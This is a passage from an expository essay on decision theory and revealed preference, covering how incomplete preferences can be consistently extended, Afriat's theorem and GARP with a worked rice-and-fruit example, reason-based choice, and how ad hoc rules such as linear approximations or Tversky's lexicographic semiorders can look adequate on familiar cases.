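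Ordinary rankings work similarly. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that a partial order consists of exactly the rankings that all its linear extensions share. When the probabilities are also unknown, the person's beliefs may be as unsettled as her desires. For that case, Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and again gets a set of expected utilities. In this set, the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world where she receives it, but at least one member must consist of an ordinary probability function and utility function.

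### Axioms that link one comparison to others

Szpilrajn's procedure works because transitivity limits which other rankings follow from a new one. Under other axioms, many more follow. Caradonna and Chambers study a large family of such axioms, which they call invariance axioms. Each requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when we change both in the same way. Independence, for example, requires this when we mix both lotteries with the same third one.

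They illustrate the difficulty with a person who eats one piece of fruit in each period, for ever. Her preferences between such streams of fruit are stationary if adding the same fruit to the front of two streams never changes their ranking. Let x and y be two particular streams, and write "apple, x" for an apple followed by x. She has four preferences:

- "apple, x" over "banana, y";
- "banana, x" over "apple, y";
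- "cherries, y" over "dragonfruit, x";
- "dragonfruit, y" over "cherries, x".

These preferences are transitive, so they have a complete and transitive extension, but none that is also stationary. A stationary extension would have to rank x against y. Suppose it ranks y at least as high as x. Then "banana, y" is at least as good as "banana, x", and "apple, y" is at least as good as "apple, x". With her first two preferences, this gives a circle: "apple, x" is better than "banana, y", which is at least as good as "banana, x", which is better than "apple, y", which is at least as good as "apple, x". If the extension instead ranks x at least as high as y, her last two preferences give a circle in the same way.

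Her preferences therefore have no stationary completion, although she has never compared x with y. Caradonna and Chambers call the additional rankings that follow from a new one its knock-on effects. There can be infinitely many of them, so adding one pair at a time and checking for circles is no longer enough. Their test uses ideas from automated theorem proving. It turns the data and the axioms into restrictions on which rankings can hold together, then combines these in pairs to derive new ones. In the fruit example, the first two preferences rule out ranking y at least as high as x, and the last two rule out ranking x at least as high as y, but completeness requires at least one of these rankings. Caradonna and Chambers prove that an invariant completion exists exactly when no combination of restrictions produces a generalised kind of circle.

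Convexity, another common assumption in economics, is roughly a taste for mixtures. If a person ranks X at least as high as Y, convexity requires her to rank any blend of the two at least as high as Y. Suppose someone prefers a cup of tea, and also a cup of coffee, to a cup that is half of each. Her preferences contain no circle, but they have no convex completion. A completion would have to rank tea against coffee, and convexity would then require the mixture to be at least as good as the lower-ranked drink, or as both if they tied, which contradicts her preference for each drink over the mixture.

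Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, turn this reasoning into a general test. If a person's preferences are convex, every blend of the options on a finite menu must be at least as good as the worst option. So must anything she ranks at least as high as one of those blends, any further blend of all these, and so on. She therefore cannot strictly prefer the worst option to anything in this collection. A menu passes the test if at least one of its options meets that condition, and a convex completion exists if and only if every finite menu passes. The menu of tea and coffee fails because she strictly prefers both to the mixture.

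Testing every menu would be slow, since 20 options that she strictly prefers to something could form over a million menus. Quah and Tang's algorithm needs at most 20 checks because it works through a single sequence of shrinking menus.

Requiring preferences to be convex doesn't always rule out more data. If a shopper buys bundles of goods at fixed prices, and some preference for more over less explains her purchases, then a convex preference explains them too. Sydney Afriat showed this for finite data sets in the 1960s. Such data can't establish whether her preferences are convex, so an analyst who wrongly assumes they are won't discover the error from her purchases.

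### Must a rational person's preferences be completable?

Decision theorists have used extensions to say what rationality requires of people who can't rank everything. Under this proposal, a person's preferences may have gaps but should be coherently extendible, meaning that some way of filling the gaps satisfies all the axioms that rationality does require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the proposal to Richard Jeffrey's 1983 work.

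One argument for this proposal is that completeness doesn't seem to belong among those axioms. Bradley reports and shares James Joyce's view that it is a structural assumption, which is used to prove a representation theorem but isn't a requirement of rationality. Bradley wants a theory that suits people with limited time and skill, who can't be expected to have an opinion about everything, and he looks for its foundations in coherently extendible preferences.

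But if Nadia has no duty to complete her preferences, it is unclear why it should matter whether she could do so without contradiction. A contradiction that would arise only if she ranked C against D seems harmless if she never compares them.

For transitivity, Suzumura's theorem answers the objection. Preferences lack a complete and transitive extension only if they already contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. The fault is in preferences the person already has, and imagining the completion only helps detect it. Similarly, nobody needs a view on every question, but if a person's beliefs can't all be true together, something is wrong with the beliefs she holds now.

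The same answer works for the Allais choices, at least for anyone who accepts independence. Suppose a fair coin decides between K and N, the two lotteries the person chose, and a second coin decides between L and M, the two she turned down. By independence, she should prefer the first arrangement, because replacing L with K improves one side of the coin and replacing M with N improves the other. But both arrangements give a 5% chance of £5 million, a 50% chance of £1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. They are the same lottery, so she would have to prefer a lottery to itself. This contradiction follows from independence and the preferences she already has, without her having to fill any gaps in them.

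The fruit example is harder to defend. Suppose x and y are unrelated streams that never settle into a repeating pattern. Then her four preferences, and everything that follows from them by transitivity and stationarity, contain no circle and leave x and y unranked. She breaks neither axiom, and a contradiction arises only if she ranks x against y. Calling her irrational therefore requires a further reason.

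A practical reason is that she may one day want to compare x with y. Bradley's *Revising incomplete attitudes* distinguishes making up one's mind from changing it. A person with coherently extendible preferences can in principle settle every open comparison without changing any preference she already has. The fruit eater can't, because any verdict on x and y would force her to give up either one of her four preferences or stationarity. An adviser who has to produce a full ranking for her would face the same problem immediately.

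This reason has little force for someone who expects never to compare the two options, perhaps because she thinks their values are too different to compare. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that a person with such preferences can still choose rationally over time. The objection seems right in her case. If her preferences satisfy the axioms wherever she has them, the lack of any completion limits what she could come to think, but it doesn't seem to make her irrational now.

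Completions can also guide the choices of someone who adopts none of them, as in Hare's prospectism. Kaivanto (2017), in *Ensemble prospectism*, proposes a version that uses the rankings from all the completions together, and argues that it is immune to Peterson's weak money pump.

Requiring preferences to be coherently extendible is also only as reasonable as the axioms the extension must satisfy. The tea and coffee drinker isn't irrational for having preferences with no convex completion. A more awkward example comes from Savage's theory, which requires preferences between prizes to be the same in every state of the world. Bradley points out that someone might generally prefer £100 to a case of wine, but prefer the wine if inflation is high. If we describe the prizes as "£100" and "a case of wine", no extension of her preferences satisfies Savage's axioms, even though her preferences are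 sensible. We could describe the first prize as "£100 when inflation is low", but Savage's theory would then require her to have preferences about an impossible outcome, receiving that prize when inflation is high.

Jeffrey's decision theory avoids Savage's impossible combinations, but it makes it harder to check whether incomplete preferences can be coherently extended. According to Konek's *Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation* (2024), Bradley's theorem for incomplete preferences in that theory assumes that a coherent extension exists, and finding a satisfactory set of axioms for such preferences is an open question. Jeffrey's theory therefore still lacks a test comparable to Suzumura's condition, which lets an analyst check a client's answers for the kind of circle it rules out.

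## How much do past choices settle about new ones?

Several complete and transitive rankings extend Nadia's answers, and Suzumura's condition doesn't single out any of them. In *The preference lattice*, Curello and Sinander (2020) prove, as a corollary of Suzumura's theorem, that if a transitive relation does not rank Y at least as high as X, it has a complete and transitive extension that ranks X strictly above Y. So if the relation leaves X and Y unranked, some extensions put X above Y and others put Y above X.

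Nadia's preferences, with everything that follows by transitivity, leave only the order of C and D open. The corollary then applies in both directions, so one extension puts C above D and another puts D above C. Asking her more about A and B wouldn't settle the order. Only a chain of answers linking C and D could, for example if she preferred C to some other flat and that flat to D.

If a person has never compared a new flat with anything, no chain of comparisons links it to the flats she has already ranked. A consistent ranking can then put it first, last or anywhere in between, however many questions she has answered about other flats. To predict where she would rank it, we have to assume something about her preferences beyond their consistency.

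### What one purchase reveals

Economists who study shopping can assume a little more, because prices show what else a shopper could have bought. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, dealt with three questions about a list of purchases:

- Consistency: could someone maximising a utility function have made them?
- Recoverability: what do they reveal about her preferences?
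- Extrapolation: what would she buy at other prices and incomes?

He answered all three without assuming any particular formula for the utility function.

Suppose Omar buys only rice and fruit, and always spends all his money. Both cost £1 a kilo, and with £10 he buys 6 kilos of rice and 4 of fruit. We can write this basket as (6, 4) and the prices as (1, 1), with rice first. The purchase reveals that he ranks (6, 4) at least as high as every other basket he could have bought for £10. He ranks it strictly above any basket that cost less than £10, because he could have bought that basket and used the change to improve it.

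Varian's test for consistency is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let q_t be the basket someone buys at prices p_t, and let p_t · q be the cost of any basket q at those prices. If p_t · q_t ≥ p_t · q, the purchase directly reveals that q_t is at least as good as q. GARP requires that whenever a chain of such comparisons leads from q_t to q_s,

p_s · q_s ≤ p_s · q_t.

If the chain ranks q_t at least as high as q_s, then q_t must not have been cheaper than q_s when the person bought q_s. Otherwise she would also have ranked q_s strictly above q_t, which is the kind of circle that Suzumura consistency excludes.

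Now suppose rice goes up to £2 and Omar has £16, which is exactly what (6, 4) costs at the new prices. He could afford 8 kilos of rice, but consistency limits him to 6. If he bought (7, 2), he would be passing over (6, 4), so he would rank (7, 2) at least as high. But (7, 2) would have cost only £9 at the old prices, when he had £10 and chose (6, 4). In general, if he buys r kilos of rice, he has 16 − 2r pounds left for fruit, and the whole basket would have cost

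r + (16 − 2r) = 16 − r

pounds at the old prices. GARP requires this to be at least 10, so r is at most 6.

### Afriat's theorem

So far we know only that buying more than 6 kilos would be inconsistent. We also need to know that some utility function could lead Omar to buy any smaller amount, and this follows from a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that earlier results by Paul Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker assumed that an observer knew what the consumer would buy at every price and income. Afriat needed only a finite list of purchases. For any such list, these statements are equivalent:

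1. Some utility function explains the purchases, and for any basket there is always a slightly different one that the person likes better.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers U_t and positive numbers λ_t, one of each for every purchase, such that U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (q_s − q_t) for every pair of purchases.
4. A continuous and concave utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains the purchases.

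We can read U_t as the utility of the basket bought at time t and λ_t as the utility of an extra pound at that time. If Omar's second purchase is (5, 6), the third statement requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ 0. The values U₁ = 0, U₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy both inequalities. If his second purchase is (7, 2), the statement requires U₂ − U₁ ≤ −λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ 0, which cannot both hold when λ₁ is positive.

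The numbers also give us a utility function. Each purchase contributes the expression U_t + λ_t p_t · (q − q_t), and the utility of a basket q is the smallest of these. For r kilos of rice and f of fruit, (6, 4) and (5, 6) give

u = the smaller of r + f − 10 and 2r + f − 15.

No basket Omar could have bought on the first occasion scores higher than (6, 4), which scores 0, and none on the second scores higher than (5, 6), which scores 1. The function therefore explains both purchases. It is less useful for predicting what he would buy with £8 at the new prices, because every way of spending that £8 scores −7. Other functions that fit both purchases would give definite but conflicting predictions.

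### How wide the range can be

Even without the second purchase, GARP rules out nothing when Omar has £8 at the new prices. He can no longer afford (6, 4), so no purchase would reveal that he prefers another bundle to it. Any amount of rice from 0 to 4 kilos, the most he can afford, is consistent with what he has already bought.

We can learn little about Omar's preferences from the first purchase because people with very different preferences could have made it. He might care only about the total weight of food, in which case all baskets costing £10 were equally good and he happened to take (6, 4). He might instead want rice and fruit only in a ratio of three to two. With £16 at the new prices, he would buy no rice in the first case and 6 kilos in the second, which are the two ends of the range.

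Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the same problem in terms of indifference curves, which join baskets a person finds equally good. A short list of purchases puts only loose limits on where a curve can run. The limits tighten as the list grows, and would determine the curve if we had purchases at every combination of prices and income. We never observe that many, so economists usually add assumptions about preferences.

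### Assumptions that carry old choices further

One common assumption is that preferences are homothetic, meaning that multiplying all the quantities in two baskets by the same positive number never changes their ranking. If Omar's preferences are homothetic, we can infer from his buying (6, 4) with £10 that he would have been happy to buy (3, 2) with £5. At the new prices, (3, 2) costs exactly £8, so whatever he buys with £8 must be at least as good. That basket must therefore have cost at least £5 at the old prices. If it contains r kilos of rice, it would have cost 8 − r pounds, so r is at most 3.

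Another common assumption is that preferences are quasilinear in one good, so adding the same amount of that good to two baskets never changes their ranking. If Omar's preferences are quasilinear in rice, we can compare (6, 4) with the £8 purchase by first removing 4 kilos of rice from (6, 4). This leaves (2, 4), which costs £8 at the new prices, so the new basket must be at least as good as (2, 4). Adding 4 kilos of rice to both shows that the new basket plus 4 kilos is at least as good as (6, 4), so it must have cost at least £10 at the old prices. It would have cost 12 − r pounds, so r is at most 2.

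| Assumption about Omar's preferences | Most rice he can buy with £8 |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 4 kilos |
| Consistent and homothetic | 3 kilos |
| Consistent and quasilinear in rice | 2 kilos |

Freer and Martinelli (2021), in *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, treat both assumptions as families of transformations that preserve rankings. Like the invariance axioms that Caradonna and Chambers study, each transformation turns a known ranking of two baskets into a ranking of two others. Freer and Martinelli prove a version of GARP for such families. They also show that, for scaling and for adding one good, requiring a person to rank every pair of baskets does not further restrict ordinary purchases, unlike for stationarity in the fruit example.

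These assumptions give narrower predictions, but a single purchase is no evidence for either. Both fit (6, 4), and both could be wrong about Omar even if he is consistent. Suppose he always buys 3 kilos of rice to live on, then spends three sevenths of what is left on more rice and the rest on fruit. With £10 at the old prices, he has £7 left after the first 3 kilos and spends £3 of it on rice, which gives (6, 4). With £8 at the new prices, he has £2 left and buys about 0.43 kilos more. His total of 3.43 kilos is above both limits because he spends a larger share of his money on rice when he is poorer, which homothetic preferences don't allow.

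If we later saw him buy 3.43 kilos, the two purchases together would satisfy GARP but would be inconsistent with homothetic preferences. Crawford and De Rock point out that such a result means the assumed form of the preferences is wrong, and the person may still be maximising some utility function.

We use the same test to work out what Omar might buy. We add one imagined purchase at a time to his record and check whether the enlarged record is still consistent with the assumption. An assumption can therefore narrow the range only if some purchase could refute it. Afriat's theorem shows that concavity fails this condition. A weaker version of homotheticity usually fails it too. This version assumes that, at fixed prices, spending on each good rises in a straight line with income, but the line need not start at zero, as with Omar's three-kilo rule. Crawford and De Rock report a result by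 Laurens Cherchye and colleagues that this assumption adds nothing to GARP unless two sets of prices in the record are proportional. It would have been true of Omar, but it would not have narrowed the range for £8.

More data can sometimes replace an assumption. According to Crawford and De Rock, Richard Blundell and colleagues made such ranges much narrower by estimating Engel curves, which show how spending on a good changes with income when prices stay the same. Suppose we learned that at the old prices Omar would spend £4.40 on (3.6, 0.8). This basket costs £8 at the new prices, so by the reasoning we used for (3, 2), he buys at most 3.6 kilos of rice with £8. That limit is looser than 3 kilos, but it is correct. But if we estimate the curve from other shoppers, we have to assume that Omar resembles them.

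### Ranking options by their properties

Scaling a basket makes sense because we can describe it by quantities. Flats, careers and policies can't be scaled this way, but they do have properties in common. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, argue that standard choice theory predicts so little about new options because it treats options as indivisible. It can represent a person's preference between teaching and banking, but not what she sees in either. They suggest that people choose by comparing a few properties that matter to them. If so, a person's past responses to those properties are evidence of how she will respond to new combinations of them.

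The formal basis is in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, which Dietrich and List published in 2013. A motivating reason, in their sense, is something true of an option that can affect how a person ranks it. They assume two things about how preferences depend on such reasons:

1. If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two options, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If she comes to care about additional reasons, but none of them is true of either option, her ranking of the two doesn't change.

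They prove that these axioms hold if and only if a single "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons generates her preferences. She ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when this relation ranks the motivating reasons true of the first at least as high as those true of the second.

In one of their examples, a person comparing health care policies might care about whether care is available to everyone and whether it is cheap for her. She ranks having both first, then universal availability alone, then low cost alone, then neither. This ranking determines her preferences whichever of these she cares about. If she cares about both, she prefers an expensive universal system to a cheap restricted one. If she cares only about her own cost, she prefers the cheap restricted system, and is indifferent between universal and restricted systems that cost her the same.

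A politician could propose any number of new systems, but with two reasons they would fall into only four combinations. If a new system matches one she has already seen on both reasons, then by the first axiom she is indifferent between them. With ten reasons there are 1,024 combinations, still far fewer than the number of possible systems.

If the combination of reasons is new as well, the two axioms are not enough. Knowing that someone likes gardens and balconies doesn't settle whether she would rather have both or just the garden, since she may find two outdoor spaces too much work. Unless we assume something about how the reasons combine, we again have unranked pairs, this time of combinations of reasons. Nadia's utility function avoided this by adding a score for rent to a score for minutes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's theory as a rebranded and more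 flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that such functions come from.

Preferences that satisfy both axioms may also turn out to have no extension when new options arrive. Dietrich and List describe someone choosing between three cars, each with exactly two of three features. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Her preferences depend on which features she cares about at the time:

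| Features she cares about | One of her preferences | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and size | Beetle over Hybrid | Speed alone beats size alone |
| Size and environment | Hummer over Beetle | Size alone beats environment alone |
| Speed and environment | Hybrid over Hummer | Environment alone beats speed alone |

Her ranking of the three cars is transitive in each of these states, and both axioms hold. But suppose a dealer adds a car that is only fast, one that is only big and one that is only environmentally friendly. If she cares about all three features, the weighing relation ranks the new cars in a circle, so she can't rank all six cars transitively while keeping her old preferences and obeying both axioms. Dietrich and List prove that this problem can't arise if, for every possible combination of reasons, the original options include one with exactly that combination. The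 original three cars don't meet this condition because none of them has only one feature.

### What has to stay the same

When we use a person's old choices to predict new ones, we assume that she still weighs properties as she did before. We also assume that the same properties matter to her, or at least that we know how the situation changes which ones matter. Dietrich and List allow the situation to affect her choices in two ways. It can change which properties she cares about. Some situations make her think about her diet and others don't, so a model based on her weekday lunches may be wrong about a wedding. Or she may always care about the same property, but whether an option has it depends on what else is available.

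In an example borrowed from Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 120, 100 and 80 grams, he takes the 100-gram slice. Offered 100, 80 and 60 grams, he takes the 80-gram slice. No ranking of slices by weight explains both choices, since he takes 100 grams over 80 the first time and 80 over 100 the second. But if we describe the slices as "largest", "second largest" and so on, he takes the second largest both times, and we can predict that he will take the 150-gram slice from a plate with slices of 200, 150 and 90 grams.

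Properties outside the model can also matter. We described Omar's baskets by rice and fruit alone, which assumes that nothing else affects how he ranks them. But rice needs cooking, so if gas became very expensive, he might switch to fruit even if food prices stayed the same, and our limits on his purchases would no longer apply. Economists call the assumption that rules this out weak separability. Demuynck and Hjertstrand say that every empirical study of consumption relies on some version of it, since no study records everything a household consumes.

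The second axiom is hard to use for prediction when we don't know which reasons a person will come to care about. Dietrich and List discuss a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. After he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, he prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so the change seems to violate the axiom. They reply that he must also have started to care about sophisticated food, which the vegan restaurant does serve. This explanation is reasonable, but someone who knew only about his new interest in wine would have predicted no change.

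An adviser can do better by asking about the reasons for a preference before a new option appears. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that unless we know a person's reasons, we are unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. Nadia's three answers about flats A to D could not show the agent why she dislikes long journeys. If she explains that she finds it hard to read on crowded buses, he has reason to expect that she would mind an hour on a quiet train less than his figure of £2 a minute suggests.

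## Why do ad hoc approximations look adequate on familiar cases?

The letting agent could not have found the cycle in his rule of thumb by checking it against Nadia's three answers, because none of them completes a cycle.

Any answers to those three questions would have been consistent, even if Nadia had tossed a coin each time. If she always names a favourite, there are eight possible sets of answers, and each fits some ranking of the four flats. A hundred questions about two hundred different flats wouldn't test her consistency either, because the answers could never form a circle.

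Asking about all six pairs would be a better test. Only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers are consistent, one for each ranking of the four flats. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would pass 37.5% of the time, or about 12% of the time with five flats and all ten pairs.

### Tests that are hard to fail

Shopping records have the same weakness. Omar had £10 when rice and fruit both cost £1 a kilo, and £16 when rice cost £2. Suppose a shopper with the same two budgets picks a point at random along each budget line. The two purchases violate GARP only if he buys less than 6 kilos of rice the first time (a 60% chance) and more than 6 the second time (a 25% chance), so he fails the test 15% of the time and passes 85%. If he has only £8 the second time, he can't fail.

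The economist Stephen Bronars proposed this random shopper as a benchmark in 1987, and Crawford and De Rock describe it as the most popular way to judge how demanding a test is. They also describe Reinhard Selten's measure, which is the share of records that pass minus the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. If Omar passes with his £10 and £16, the theory scores 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. A theory that allows every outcome scores zero, even though every record passes.

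Annual spending data often make weak tests for a similar reason. In their survey of earlier results, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) note in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. A household can then afford last year's basket this year, but could not have afforded this year's basket last year, so its purchases can't contradict each other. Experimenters can choose budgets that cross, and some have found many violations. In one experiment with ten budgets and eight goods, 57% of subjects violated GARP, though few severely. People do surprisingly well in other settings. Andreoni and colleagues mention a study in which even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently.

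Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, used data on 38 long-term patients at a psychiatric hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, milk and clothes. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled prices, so that some varied by a factor of four. Nine patients violated GARP. Varian measured how much of a week's spending each violation appeared to waste. If a patient spent 100 tokens when 97 would have bought a basket she ranked at least as high, her choice was 97% efficient. All but 14 of the 266 weekly choices were fully efficient, and 98% were at least 95% efficient. (The paper gives the total as 256, but 38 patients over seven weeks make 266.)

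These patients came very close to maximising a utility function, which is more impressive than it would be in annual data because the price changes were large. But Varian doesn't report how random purchases at the same prices would have scored, and tolerating some waste makes any test easier to pass. If we let the random shopper with Omar's budgets waste 5% each time, his pass rate rises from 85% to about 90%. The test in *Are consumers rational* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that a consumer buys at random, and counts her as approximately rational only if her purchases are enough evidence to reject that assumption.

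Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper whose ten purchases pass a test of rationality with a student who guesses her way through a ten-question multiple-choice exam. They assume that the shopper's purchases change smoothly with prices and income, and that the analyst observes her at randomly drawn prices and incomes. With enough observations, any smooth function that fits the record must then be close, on average, to what she buys at prices and incomes drawn in the same way. If her behaviour is far from rational, no rational model will fit that many observations.

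The guarantee from Gauthier and colleagues can require a very large number of observations. Ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the acceptable error multiplies that number by 32 with two goods and by more than 8,000 with ten. They present their results as showing what is possible in principle, since an analyst would also need to know how sharply demand can change.

A short record is even weaker support for a particular model. By Afriat's theorem, a record that passes GARP fits some utility function, but the analyst may have picked a different one, or a rule that doesn't correspond to any utility function.

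### Straight lines and curved preferences

A perfectly consistent rule can also look better than it is, because most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short range. Suppose a commute of m minutes each way is as bad for Nadia as paying another m²/40 pounds a week. A 30-minute commute then costs her the equivalent of £22.50, and around that point each extra minute costs about £1.50. The agent mostly shows her flats half an hour from work, so he uses the tangent to the curve at 30 minutes:

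cost = 22.5 + 1.5 × (m − 30).

The tangent is too low by exactly (m − 30)²/40 pounds.

| Commute each way | True weekly cost | Cost on the linear rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | £10.00 | £7.50 | £2.50 |
| 30 minutes | £22.50 | £22.50 | £0 |
| 40 minutes | £40.00 | £37.50 | £2.50 |
| 50 minutes | £62.50 | £52.50 | £10.00 |
| 120 minutes | £360.00 | £157.50 | £202.50 |

Between 20 and 40 minutes, the error is never more than £2.50, which is hard for the agent to notice in her answers about flats whose rents differ by £30. Then a relative offers her a room two hours from work for £40 a week, which is £200 less than flat B. Under the linear rule, the extra 90 minutes cost her £135, so the agent advises her to take the room, but she would actually need to save £337.50 to make up for the extra travel.

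The agent's price of £1.50 a minute was right at 30 minutes, but he was wrong to keep using it for longer commutes. If he had raised the price as the commute got longer, charging m/20 pounds for each further minute at a length of m minutes, the total from 30 to 120 minutes would have been £337.50.

A small error can reverse a ranking when two options are close. Adding rent to the true cost of the commute gives £280 for flat C and £282.50 for flat D, so Nadia slightly prefers C. The linear rule gives £277.50 and £272.50, which puts D first, even though the rule matches all three of her recorded answers.

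Expected utility can itself be an approximation of this kind. Systematic violations of the independence axiom, such as the Allais choices, threatened a large body of economics built on expected utility. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, showed that much of the analysis survives if preferences between lotteries are smooth. Let V(X) be the value a person places on lottery X. If Y differs only slightly from X, then

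V(Y) − V(X) ≈ Σ [p_Y(o) − p_X(o)] u_X(o),

where u_X is her local utility function at X. For small changes she behaves almost exactly as if she were maximising the expected value of u_X. But, as Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, points out, the local utility function does not stay the same under large changes in risk.

Suppose someone values a lottery at its average winnings in pounds minus a hundredth of their variance, a measure of their spread. She then values a chance p of winning £40 at 24p + 16p² pounds, so a 10% chance is worth £2.56 to her. Her local utilities at the 10% lottery make each extra percentage point worth about 27 pence, and they predict her value for an 11% chance to within a fifth of a penny. For a certain £40, which she values at £40, the same utilities give only £27.04. An analyst who had seen her choose only between lotteries close to the 10% one would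 have little reason to doubt that she satisfies the independence axiom.

### Rules that compare two options at a time

The agent's original rule has a different fault, because it compares flats in pairs without scoring each one. A stricter version takes the cheaper flat unless the commutes differ by more than 10 minutes, in which case it takes the flat with the shorter commute. Suppose three flats are 20, 28 and 36 minutes from work and cost £300, £290 and £280. The rule ranks the second above the first and the third above the second, since each step saves £10 and adds only 8 minutes. But the first and third differ by 16 minutes, so it ranks the first above the third.

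Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. She picks the higher-scoring applicant if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. This policy seems sensible, but it can produce circular preferences.

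Tversky designed five gambles to detect people using such a rule. They ranged from gamble a, with a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, to gamble e, with an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. The cards printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as shaded parts of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge.

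Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose first choices suggested the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. The first student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. Six of the eight had circular preferences by this measure, and the result was statistically significant for five of them.

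The pattern depended on how far apart the gambles' probabilities were. Among 36 other students, 13 met Tversky's criterion for circular choices with the original gambles. When he doubled the gaps between probabilities, only six did.

Preferences can form a circle even when a person counts every small difference. Suppose she values a difference of δ minutes between two commutes at £δ²/10 and compares that with the difference in rent. A difference of 8 minutes costs £6.40, less than the £10 saved, so she prefers the cheaper flat. But a difference of 16 minutes costs £25.60, more than the £20 saved, so she prefers the more expensive one, and the three flats again form a circle. Nadia's m²/40 is also curved, but it can't produce a circle because it applies to each flat's own commute and not to the gap between two flats.

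Suppose a person compares options feature by feature, applies an increasing function to each difference and adds up the results. Tversky proved that with three or more features, the person's preferences are sure to be transitive only if every function is linear. With two features, transitivity requires the functions to be the same apart from a change of unit.

A second experiment, on choosing between college applicants, also produced circular preferences, and none of the students realised that theirs were circular. Some denied it emphatically and asked to see the records. Tversky explains that such circles are easy to miss in ordinary life because people rarely compare their final choice with options they have already rejected. He gives the example of a man who goes to buy a basic car for $2,089. The man adds power steering for $78 because the difference seems negligible, then a radio for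 $47 and power brakes for $64, and eventually ends up with a fully equipped car at $2,593. He might well prefer the basic car to this one.

Researchers dispute how often people really have circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider Tversky's data and find that unambiguous evidence is lacking. One difficulty is that a person who changes her mind can appear to have circular preferences when she never does. If she ranks three gambles equally often as *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*, she chooses *a* over *b* two thirds of the time, and does the same for *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

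A single ranking can satisfy at most two of three comparisons that form a circle, such as a over c, c over e and e over a. If someone's choices come from a mix of consistent rankings, the rates of these three choices therefore add up to at most 2. Tversky's first student chose a over c in 70% of trials, c over e in 60% and e over a in 85%. These rates add up to 2.15, but with 20 trials per pair, chance could easily explain the excess.

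Later work also suggests that few people follow Tversky's rule. Birnbaum (2010) found that few individuals' choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. But Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which circles could be the most common pattern. Like Tversky, they had to choose their options carefully to produce circles. An analyst who works with whatever options come along is much less likely to notice that a rule produces circles.

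### Adding exceptions

When a rule gives a wrong answer, it is tempting to keep it and add an exception. Suppose the agent starts with "take the cheaper flat". Nadia prefers B to D, which is £20 cheaper, so he adds "unless it is 20 minutes further away". When she then turns down a cheap ground-floor flat, he adds "and never take the ground floor", which makes his rule fit everything she has told him.

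Next, he has to choose between a third-floor flat and a more expensive ground-floor flat that is 25 minutes closer to Nadia's work. Under one exception he should avoid the first flat, and under the other he should avoid the second. None of Nadia's choices involved both exceptions, so he can put either one first without contradicting her. With ten exceptions, there are 45 pairs that might conflict like this. If he allows himself an exception for every case, he could fit any answers she might have given, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the rule is right, and Selten's measure would give the rule a score of zero.

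Something similar happens when statisticians adjust a formula's weights to fit the cases they have. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few measurements, such as predicting students' later success from their test scores and earlier grades. The figures are correlations with the actual outcomes, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

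| What the formula predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, same cases | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In both groups of students, the fitted weights did best on the cases used to choose them but worse than equal weights on new cases, because they had partly fitted chance patterns in the sample. With 861 patients, the fitted weights did as well on new cases as on the original ones and clearly beat equal weights. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 observations for each measurement before expecting fitted weights to beat equal weights.

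### When a crude rule predicts well

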